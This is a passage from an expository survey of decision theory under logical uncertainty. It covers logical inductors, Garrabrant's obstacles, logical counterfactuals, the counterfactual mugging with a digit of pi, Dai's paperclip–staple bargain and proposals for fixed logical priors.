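| Risky option | 1/2 | 0 | Sure option |

An omniscient agent knows which row is true. If the first row is true, the risky option is worth more, so an agent that always takes the option worth most would choose the risky one instead. If the second is true, the sure option is worth more, and the agent would choose that. No deterministic agent can know what both options are worth and always take the better one.

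An uncertain agent has a similar problem if it uses the simple formula. Let r be the probability it assigns to its program choosing the sure option. The risky option then appears to be worth r. The agent chooses the risky option when r is above 1/2 and the sure option when r is below 1/2, so it always chooses the option it considered less likely.

Fallenstein's algorithm avoids the contradiction by calculating what each option is worth given that the program takes it. The sure option is then worth 1/2 and the risky option is worth 0, so the program takes the sure option. The algorithm does not calculate what the risky option would have yielded if the program turned it down.

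Agents learn to do the same without conditional probabilities in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality, where they test rules that promise rewards. Suppose such an agent gets the offer every round. The sure option guarantees 1/2, so the agent must eventually average at least 1/2 per round. The risky option gives nothing whenever the agent takes it. If the agent took it in 10% of rounds, it would average only 0.45, so the share of such rounds must shrink to zero.

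The same reasoning leads these agents to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two of them can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round. They do not prove that the agents must cooperate. The theory guarantees each player an average reward of only 1, which it could get by always defecting.

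### Options that the agent never tries

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that an agent can take 5 instead of 10 forever if it gets its conditional probabilities from a logical inductor, a market that prices mathematical statements. The agent gets utility 0.5 for taking 5 and 1 for taking 10. It uses the market's prices to calculate its expected utility conditional on each choice, and makes the choice with the higher value.

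Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It trades conditional contracts, which are void if their condition does not hold, to keep the market's expected utility at about 0.5 given that the agent takes 5 and at about 0 given that the agent takes 10. The agent therefore takes 5. The trader's forecast for 5 was correct and its contracts on 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. The market still meets the definition of a logical inductor, because no trader can profit from the forecast for 10 if the agent never takes 10.

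A commenter asked whether the trader would lose its money if the market gave each action some minimum probability. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that a conditional contract loses money only if its condition comes true, so giving some probability to the agent taking 10 would not be enough. Eisenstat also noted that this example can be fixed if the market respects simple logical connections and gives everything already proved a probability of 1. The example represents harder problems, in which the agent cannot prove what each option yields and has to generalise from experience.

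The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory avoid this trap. Even if one rule promises 0 for taking 10, another can promise 1. The agent cannot keep rejecting the second rule without testing it, and the rule passes every test.

An agent that uses a logical inductor can instead force itself to explore. Whenever the market gives an option a probability below some small number ε, the agent takes that option. This resembles the chicken rule, except that the agent sometimes acts on it. With ε at 1%, the agent learns that 10 is better than 5 and takes 5 only about 1% of the time. Garrabrant objects that one disastrous choice in every hundred is too many for an agent that makes many decisions.

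Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an option may have different results when taken unpredictably than when taken routinely. In one of Garrabrant's examples, the agent gets a small reward for taking 10 and a much larger one if the market assigns a high probability to its taking 5. Its utility is (amount taken + 100 × market's probability of 5) / 1,000.

| Market's probability that the agent takes 5 | Utility of taking 5 | Utility of taking 10 |
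|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| 1% | 0.006 | 0.011 |

Whenever the agent explores, the market's probability is already fixed, so 10 is always better by 0.005. The agent learns to take 10, the market's probability adjusts to reflect this, and the agent ends up with about 0.011 when it could have had about 0.104. The same happens in the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent cannot foresee an exploratory defection, so defecting gives the agent more utility, and the agent learns to defect.

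Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an applicant for a security guard job. An interviewer who can read the applicant's source code might overlook a one-off, unpredictable theft but would never hire a habitual thief. The applicant could conclude from its experiments that stealing is a good policy.

### Randomising on purpose

An agent can also make its choice genuinely random, so that nobody can predict it exactly. This helps keep its *regret* low, which is a standard goal in theories of learning. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned from another option than from the one it took. A deterministic agent facing the Simplified Adversarial Offer has a regret of 1/2 in every round, because the other option would always have paid 1/2 more. But if the agent chooses each option with probability 1/2, and the offer depends on a separate run of the program with its own random draws,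 both options are worth 1/2 on average and its regret is zero.

Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice. To predict such an agent exactly, an adversary would need its source code, the state of its random number generator and any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. They still object to making randomness a requirement of rationality. They think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent faces, and that it would be odd for the theory to depend on agents rarely being unable to randomise.

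They also object that an agent with low regret can still earn little, and illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses option 1, which is like taking one box. Option 1 is worth 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 is always worth p/4 more.

| Probability of choosing option 1 | Expected earnings | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
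| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always chooses option 2 and earns 0.25 instead of 0.75. Its regret is zero only because it has made option 2 no better than option 1. A causal decision theorist might still defend option 2, but could not argue that the agent earns more by choosing it.

The Simplified Adversarial Offer shows the same conflict. If the agent chooses the sure option with probability 3/4, the risky option is worth 3/4, and the agent earns 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 ≈ 0.56 on average. This is more than the 0.5 it earns with zero regret.

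### Logical counterfactuals

The methods so far replace the question "what would happen if my program output s?" with one about proofs, conditional probabilities or past results. A *logical counterfactual* would answer the original question directly, by describing what would be true if a computation had an output that it does not actually have. Soares and Fallenstein discuss two attempts to define logical counterfactuals.

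The first method uses a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In an ordinary causal graph of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's action has its own node, so changing one action doesn't change the other. Soares and Fallenstein add a node for the algorithm that both players run, with arrows to both actions. To evaluate an output, the agent sets this node to that output and follows the arrows. The graph can also represent an opponent that copies the agent's action 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Since 80% is above the threshold of 75%, the agent cooperates.

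This works when someone has already drawn the graph, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for drawing it. Such a method would have to find exact copies of the agent and work out what would happen to every other algorithm that roughly predicts it.

The second attempt uses proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and follows the first strategy that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. It does not need to locate its copies, because any proof about the outcome has to account for them. An agent that reasons this way about itself gets the best outcome for which there is a proof, for the same reason that the chicken rule works.

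The method can fail when it evaluates a different program. Suppose a program always outputs "low", which pays 1, while "medium" would pay 2 and "high" would pay 3. Since the program provably never outputs "medium", the statement "if it outputs medium, it gets 3" is provable, and the method may select "medium" as the program's best option.

Predictive power can even put the agent at a disadvantage. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Slepnev, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player wins the amount they wrote, and otherwise both win nothing. A human who has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, because it would win nothing with a higher number.

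Another idea is for the agent to trust "if I output s, I get u" when this has a short proof and there is no comparably short proof that the agent does not output s. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* presents a case against this, in which option 1 gives 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while option 2 always gives 5. The agent takes option 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if I take option 1, I get 10", and otherwise takes option 2.

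There is a short proof that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0, even though Peano arithmetic is consistent and so intuitively the agent would get 10. The agent takes option 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so yields 10. Peano arithmetic can then also prove that the agent takes option 1 and gets 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, in which case option 1 pays 0.

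This proof is not spurious in the earlier sense, because it does not rely on proving that the agent avoids option 1. Peano arithmetic cannot prove that, since doing so would also prove its own consistency. The test based on proof length would therefore accept that option 1 yields 0, although it would have yielded 10.

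## Choosing a strategy before the fact is known

An agent's best strategy can change when it learns a mathematical fact, even though its utilities stay the same. Usually this does no harm. Ruth accepts her bet on a digit of pi while she gives "even" a probability of 1/2. If she learned that the digit was odd, she would decline the bet and be glad she had checked. But sometimes what an agent gets if the digit is odd depends on what it would have done if the digit were even. It can then lose by acting on the answer, and it can predict this before it learns the digit.

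### The counterfactual mugging with a logical coin

Suppose an honest predictor, who is never wrong about Ruth, computes a distant digit of pi that she doesn't know. If the digit is even, the predictor asks her for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 if it had been even. Ruth knows all this. The predictor now tells her that the digit is even and asks for the money. She confirms the digit on a computer.

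This is the *counterfactual mugging* with a logical coin. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the original problem, which uses a coin toss, to a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. Before Ruth learns the digit, her table looks like this.

| | Odd | Even | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on request | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Paying is worth ½ × 10,000 + ½ × (−100) = 4,950, so Ruth would like to be someone who pays. Once she knows that the digit is even, "odd" has probability 0, so paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0. Only the probabilities in the table have changed. By the threshold formula, paying is better whenever "odd" has a probability above 100/10,100, or about 1%, so Ruth has to be almost certain that the digit is even before refusing looks better.

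Causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing at that point, because both use the agent's current probabilities. Before that point, their recommendations can differ. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, a causal agent would commit to paying only if it could do so before the predictor examined it. A later commitment could not influence the prediction. An evidential agent would normally commit at any time before it learned how the coin had landed. Either agent, acting early enough, should pay up to $4,950 for a way to bind itself. A free answer never hurts an agent on its own, but here the predictor rewards or punishes Ruth for what she would do with it.

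*Updateless choice* makes such commitments unnecessary. The agent chooses the strategy that is best according to the probabilities it held before learning the fact, and follows that strategy afterwards. It does not have to avoid information. Soto (2024) explains in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that the agent decides beforehand whether a given action should depend on a given piece of information.

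In Wei Dai's original 2009 version of updateless decision theory, the agent chose one action at a time. Demski and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an agent that must press a red or a green button, loses its memory of doing so, and then must press one again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be red with probability q, green is worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so it chooses red when q is above 2/3. An agent that compares whole strategies chooses green both times, because that strategy is worth $10. Dai changed the theory in 2010 so that the agent compares whole strategies.

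Ruth might object that paying helps her only in a case that didn't happen. *Counterfactual Mugging*, another reference page, describes a symmetric version in which paying helps in both cases. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer however the coin lands. But an agent that takes both the result and its behaviour in the other case as given sees only that paying would make it $100 poorer, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing.

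### Dai's bargain

Dai's problem about logical coins has two agents. One cares only about the number of paperclips and the other only about staples. A predictor has computed the millionth digit of pi and found that it is odd, so it has made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put the paperclip maximiser in control. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples and put the staple maximiser in control.

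The paperclip maximiser checks the digit and agrees that it is odd. The staple maximiser then asks it to hand over control, arguing that both would have agreed to this before either knew the digit. The number of paperclips depends on the digit as follows.

| | Odd | Even | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps control | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Each hands over control | 0 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

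Before the paperclip maximiser knows the digit, handing over control has an expected value of half of 10²⁰ paperclips and keeping control has an expected value of half of 10¹⁰, so the agreement is ten billion times better. The staple maximiser gains just as much from the agreement, because its table has the same numbers with the columns swapped. But now that the paperclip maximiser knows the digit, keeping control gives it 10¹⁰ paperclips and handing over gives it none.

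The agreement works only if the two agents decide alike. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each would do better by keeping control while the other handed it over. If the paperclip maximiser does not believe that the other agent would have given up control had their positions been reversed, it has no reason to give up control, regardless of what it knew about the digit.

Dai also asked how much knowledge an agent should set aside. If an agent should honour the agreement it would have made before learning the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also honour one it would have made before learning the first digit, or before learning that 1 + 1 = 2.

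### Slepnev's argument for paying

Slepnev (2012), in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, turned Dai's problem into a version of the mugging and gave an argument for paying.

1. An AI has to write a successor program, P, which will face the mugging. The AI will get whatever P wins or loses. It cannot compute the digit itself, but P will have enough computing power to do so.
2. All that matters about P is whether it pays when the predictor asks. Writing P therefore means settling one yes-or-no question.
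3. If the answer is yes, the AI gets $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the answer is no, it gets nothing.
4. Answering yes is therefore the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 on "odd" and loses $100 on "even". An AI that gives each parity a probability of 1/2, and acts on such probabilities, should accept.
5. So it should write a P that pays, although P will be able to prove that the digit is even.
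6. An agent should do whatever it would have programmed its successor to do. If the AI faces the mugging itself, it should pay too, however obvious the digit has become.

The first five steps require little more than a willingness to bet on digits of pi. The dispute is about the sixth. Without it, an agent that is getting better at mathematics has a reason to rewrite its own program to constrain its later self. While it cannot compute the digit, it wants its later self to pay, but once the digit is as obvious to it as 1 = 1, it will refuse.

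Demski and colleagues prove that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself if it chooses its whole strategy using a fixed prior. They assume that the agent's results depend only on how it behaves, not on how its program arrives at that behaviour. If the agent could rewrite itself into a program that pays, it could also follow the strategy "pay" without rewriting itself. Both options lead to the same behaviour and so have the same expected utility. They do not find this theorem very satisfying, because the agent has to choose its response to every possible situation in one huge computation, which no real agent could carry out.

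Slepnev was uneasy about the conclusion because it seems to require an agent to keep caring about worlds in which 2 + 2 = 5, and to accept bargains that help its copies there, even after working out that 2 + 2 = 4.

### Worlds that cannot exist

The most direct objection is that the other case is impossible. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but if the millionth digit of pi is odd, it is odd in every consistent world. The 10²⁰ paperclips that the staple maximiser would have made do not exist in any possible history, so an agent that cares about paperclips gives up 10¹⁰ real ones and gets none in return.

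The same is true of any lost bet on a digit. If Ruth bets on "even" and the digit is odd, she could never have won, yet the bet was a good one at her odds. A comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out that a bet without enforcement has the same form as the mugging. Each side agrees to pay if it loses because the other side would have paid if it had lost. The loser then has to decide whether to hand over money that can no longer gain her anything, although people who pay such debts can make bets that others can't.

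This reply is limited because a person who pays a debt usually expects to bet again, and nobody has promised Ruth a second mugging. If she faced 1,000 muggings on different digits, a policy of paying would earn her about $4.95 million, because about half of the digits would be odd. But she would then be paying for the sake of other real muggings, which doesn't settle the hard case of a single mugging on a single digit.

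The way the predictor picked the digit also matters, as it did when Ruth's friend might have known the answer before offering her a bet. Suppose there is a probability r that the predictor looked for a digit it knew to be even, so that Ruth could only lose, and that it otherwise picked a digit without looking. Paying is then worth

(1 − r) × 4,950 − r × 100,

which is positive as long as r is below about 0.98. So suspicion gives Ruth a reason to refuse only if she is nearly certain that the predictor chose the digit to take her money.

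A commenter on Slepnev's post thought the argument answered a different question from the one Dai had asked. Someone deciding what kind of AI to write should very probably write one that pays. It is less clear that someone who already knows the digit, and never made any commitment, should pay. Steps 1 to 5 of Slepnev's argument deal with the designer. Step 6 requires the further assumption that an agent's reasons come from the strategy it would have chosen, even after it has learned that one of the two cases never existed.

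### What the predictor has to work out

Another objection is that the mugging is not well defined. If the digit is odd, the predictor has to determine what Ruth would have done if it had been even and she had checked. But since the digit is odd, "Ruth checks the digit and finds that it is even" describes a mistake or an impossibility. The predictor needs a logical counterfactual, and Meulemans and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these still had no good mathematical definition.

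The predictor has several ways around this.

- It can lie. It tells a copy of Ruth's program that the digit is even, gives it no chance to check, and sees what it does. This makes the problem perfectly clear, but Ruth no longer verifies anything.
- It can edit the program. It finds the step that works out the digit, makes that step return "even", and runs the result. This may be feasible for a remote digit, which affects little else in the program. It is hard to see what one would edit to make 1 an even number.
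- It can compare proofs. If "the digit is even, so Ruth pays" has a much shorter proof than "the digit is even, so Ruth refuses", the predictor concludes that she would pay. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested this, and another asked why an agent should suffer if the digit happened to have a very short proof of its own.

The answer may differ between methods, so Ruth's best strategy can depend on which one the predictor uses. Dai's bargain has no predictor of this kind, but each agent still has to judge what the other would have done in the impossible case.

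If the predictor runs a copy of Ruth, she has a further reason to pay. As in Neal's defence of taking one box, she might be the copy, in which case the $100 isn't real and paying it earns the real Ruth $10,000. *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016) reports Garrabrant's version of this argument, in which even a careful proof would not assure her that the digit is even, because the predictor could have tampered with the copy's calculations. The argument is strong if the predictor simulates her in detail, but has no force if it reasons about her program without running it.

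### Could the successor compute the digit first?

Slepnev's second step treats P as a single yes or no. But P will be able to compute the digit, so the AI could write a program that computes it and then decides. In most problems this is the right way to use a fact that will become available later, and it seems to let the AI write P without betting before the digit is known.

Computing the digit makes no difference in the mugging, because the predictor asks for money only if the digit is even. Once asked, P already knows what the computation would show, so "compute the digit, and pay only if it is odd" is the same strategy as "refuse".

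| Program for P | Odd | Even | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on request | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Compute, pay only if odd | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle program earns nothing when the digit is odd, because the predictor considers what it would have done on finding an even digit.

Even with this reply, it is odd that the predictor's request for money tells P which of the two cases is real, and so how much each part of its strategy is worth. An updateless agent ordinarily treats an observation as showing where it is among a fixed set of possible worlds, and it still cares about all of them. But a mathematical observation shows that some of those worlds were never possible. Some commenters on Slepnev's post concluded from this that P should refuse, while others thought mathematical uncertainty should be treated like any other kind.

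When the AI learns the digit also matters. If it could compute the digit before writing P, and the predictor examined only the finished program, it would write a program that refuses if the digit is even and one that pays if it is odd. The expected value would be ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 0 = 5,000, slightly more than 4,950. Learning a fact before fixing a strategy can therefore help an agent, and the problem arises only when the agent learns it afterwards and then has a reason to change its strategy.

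### A fixed logical prior

If Slepnev is right, the agent needs a *logical prior*, a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it uses to choose strategies and never revises. A possible objection is that such an agent could never use mathematics, because it would treat every digit as a coin toss forever.

It can avoid this by choosing which program to run instead of which answer to give. Another comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes two envelopes. One contains $100 and opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. Under the fixed prior, opening an envelope at random is worth ½ × 100 − ½ × 10,000 = −4,950, while "do the computation, then open the envelope it indicates" is worth 100. The agent runs the computation if it has time and opens neither envelope if it doesn't. Its prior stays at 1/2 throughout. With the same prior, it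 pays in the mugging, where acting on the computation would lose it the $10,000.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt by Slepnev and Paul Christiano to build such an agent. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) Like Fallenstein's algorithm, theirs gives weight to logically impossible cases. It starts with a list of theories, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is even" and ordinary arithmetic plus "the digit is odd". One of the two contradicts itself, but nobody can show which without computing the digit.

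To value a program B, the agent picks a theory at random by its weight, then picks a random valid proof in that theory, with short proofs more likely than long ones. It keeps only proofs of "if I run B, my utility is u", and the probability of each u is its share of the proofs kept. If B pays, the short proofs give −100 in the "even" theory and 10,000 in the "odd" theory, so paying is worth 4,950 if the two theories count equally. For a straight bet on the digit, both theories have short proofs that "compute the digit and bet on the result" wins, so the agent computes the digit before betting.

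This was the third idea the workshop tried. The first was to build theories one axiom at a time, adding each new statement or its negation at random, as long as no short proof showed a contradiction. This can get stuck, because a statement and its negation may both lead to short contradictions. The second was to score every theory by how many consistency tests it passed, and to say that A counterfactually implies B if the best theory containing both A and B scores as high as the best theory containing A. But adding either "arithmetic is consistent" or "arithmetic is inconsistent" to arithmetic creates no contradiction, so under this rule arithmetic would imply both.

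*Naturalistic Logical Updates* proposes a different prior. Under it, an agent should respond to a proof reported by another computer running the same theorem prover just as it would to a proof of its own. With such a prior, an agent facing a problem with no links to impossible worlds should behave almost as if it had learned the theorem. The post constructs a computable prior with this property, but does not show that its probabilities converge to consistent values as proofs accumulate, and does not account for long, failed attempts to prove something.

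### Why a logical prior is hard to define

Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, describes the difficulty as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the agent knows the digit, it trades off results in the "even" world against results in the "odd" world, so in effect it cares about both. Once it learns the digit, it cares about only one. Its utilities for outcomes stay the same, but its earlier and later selves conflict as if they had different goals.

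An agent facing an unknown physical fact can keep its earlier self's probabilities and use them to choose an action for each possible observation. If the fact is mathematical, the agent needs what Benson-Tilsen calls a *thin* prior. Computing the prior more precisely must not add new mathematical facts to it, because the agent would then be updating unintentionally. But the prior must contain enough information to predict what each strategy leads to, and it must let the agent use the results of later computations. These requirements are hard to satisfy together because predicting a strategy's consequences is itself mathematics.

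A logical inductor, a market that prices mathematical statements, does not meet the first requirement. Its price for a statement about a remote digit of pi moves away from 50 cents once traders have had time to compute the digit, even without an instruction to take the digit into account. The later market also provides no way to find what its prices would have been if the computation had come out the other way.

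The agent could instead run the market briefly, freeze its prices, and use them to decide everything that follows, including what to compute next. Benson-Tilsen calls this a *small* prior. It probably gives a stable agent, but only in a trivial sense. We can say only that the agent does whatever looked best when the prices froze.

Another candidate was a universal inductor, which predicts a sequence by giving more weight to patterns with short descriptions. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why it doesn't work. A very short program can print the digits of pi forever, while a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it takes longer to describe. A powerful universal inductor therefore predicts the remote digits correctly even without being given any arithmetic, which leaves the agent no uncertainty to use.

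Mathematics alone may not pick out one correct thin prior. Benson-Tilsen notes that a good one may depend partly on human judgment, as utilities do. This at least suggests an answer to Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2. The designer can build known facts into the prior from the start. An agent that has always known that 1 + 1 = 2 never gave the alternative any weight, so it has no reason to pay in a mugging based on that alternative.

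### Garrabrant's second obstacle

Garrabrant states the problem precisely for agents that use logical inductors. It is the second of two obstacles he describes. In the first, an agent keeps taking 5 because it never learns what taking 10 would yield.

In each round, the agent learns a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and takes 5 or 10. A much more powerful predictor does not know the bit. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say 100, to the extent that the predictor expects it to take 5 when the bit is 0.

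| Strategy | Bit is 1 | Bit is 0 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take 10 if the bit is 1, 5 if it is 0 | 110 | 5 | 57.5 |
| Always take 5 | 105 | 5 | 55 |

The agent takes 10 almost every time. When the bit is 1, the agent can't influence what it would have done had the bit been 0. When the bit is 0, the prediction no longer matters to the agent. Either way, it prefers 10 to 5, so it misses the large reward.

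Garrabrant thinks problems like this are common. Someone with no secret may still refuse to answer questions, even though it hurts her socially, so that her silence reveals nothing when she does have one. Poker players likewise have to consider, when playing weak hands, what others will infer about their strong ones.

An agent with an ordinary prior could go back to the probabilities it held before it saw the bit, compare the three strategies, and pick the second. A logical inductor has no comparable prior to return to, because its early prices come from traders that have done very little computation. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) suggests using a system of logical counterfactuals to work out how the agent would have done with another strategy, but that requires a solution to Garrabrant's first obstacle.

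### Priors that are badly wrong

Demski and colleagues call the early prices of a logical inductor "terrible" because they can be almost anything. An agent that always followed these prices would carry out whatever commitments it favoured when it knew least. Demski and colleagues want the agent to follow its later, better judgment unless it has a reason not to, and they use a variant of the mugging to show when it would have such a reason.

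The predictor asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid on heads. The coin's bias is unknown, with every value equally likely, and the agent first sees 18 practice tosses. If all 18 land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is 19/20.

If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those 18 heads, paying is worth 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 10 = −4.50, and the agent should refuse. With such a predictor, it should refuse whenever the probability of heads is above 10/11. The predictor might instead average over every result the practice tosses could have given. Paying after 18 heads then also raises the reward in cases where those tosses went differently, and the agent should pay regardless of what it has seen. So an updateless agent acts on a piece of evidence only when the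 predictor takes that evidence as given.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to treat the results of its own computations in the same way, but it is unclear what should count as one observation, since thinking for another hour may shift thousands of probabilities at once. A strategy would have to specify an action for every complete list of beliefs the agent might hold, and a logical inductor cannot price statements that are as long as the list of its own future prices. Demski and colleagues describe an unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat that adds rules for such long statements, so that each change in the market's prices can be treated as an ordinary response to evidence. They conjecture, but have not proved, that this construction, with some further conditions, will allow a workable theory.

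Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, doubts that a fixed logical prior is safe. A wrong belief about the world normally does limited damage because evidence corrects it. But an updateless agent keeps acting on its initial beliefs, so one early mistake in mathematics could commit it permanently to a bad strategy. If its prior gave a probability of 1/2 to 7 × 8 = 54, it would keep paying predictors who would have rewarded it if that were true. Wyeth prefers an agent that makes commitments over time, using everything it knows when it makes each one. This agent would pay in muggings it had foreseen before it knew the digit, and refuse in the rest. It could still commit too early, and its eventual behaviour might be hard to analyse.

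*Geometric UDT* (Demski 2025) treats the agent's hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they cannot agree, the agent acts as it would if it updated on what it learned. Otherwise, it picks the strategy that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. In the symmetric mugging, the parties are "odd" and "even", and each gains $9,900 from paying, so they agree to it. In the original mugging, "even" would lose $100 by paying, so there is no agreement and the agent refuses. Dai's bargain fails too, because under "odd" the paperclip maximiser would give up 10¹⁰ paperclips for nothing. The method also yields no compromise if two hypotheses have exactly opposite preferences, because no strategy can then benefit both.

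The result depends on how one divides the hypotheses among parties. If "odd" and "even" belong to a single party, paying gains that party 4,950 on average, so the agent pays. *Coherent Care* (Demski, 2026) suggests dividing them by what the agent is unsure whether to care about. An agent that wants utility only in the real world, whichever that turns out to be, can treat the digit as a question about what to care about and refuse to pay. An agent that has decided to care about both cases in proportion to its prior should pay, but it must then decide which mathematical truths the prior already contains. Demski considers this a disadvantage of updateless choice, since causal and evidential agents need only their current beliefs.
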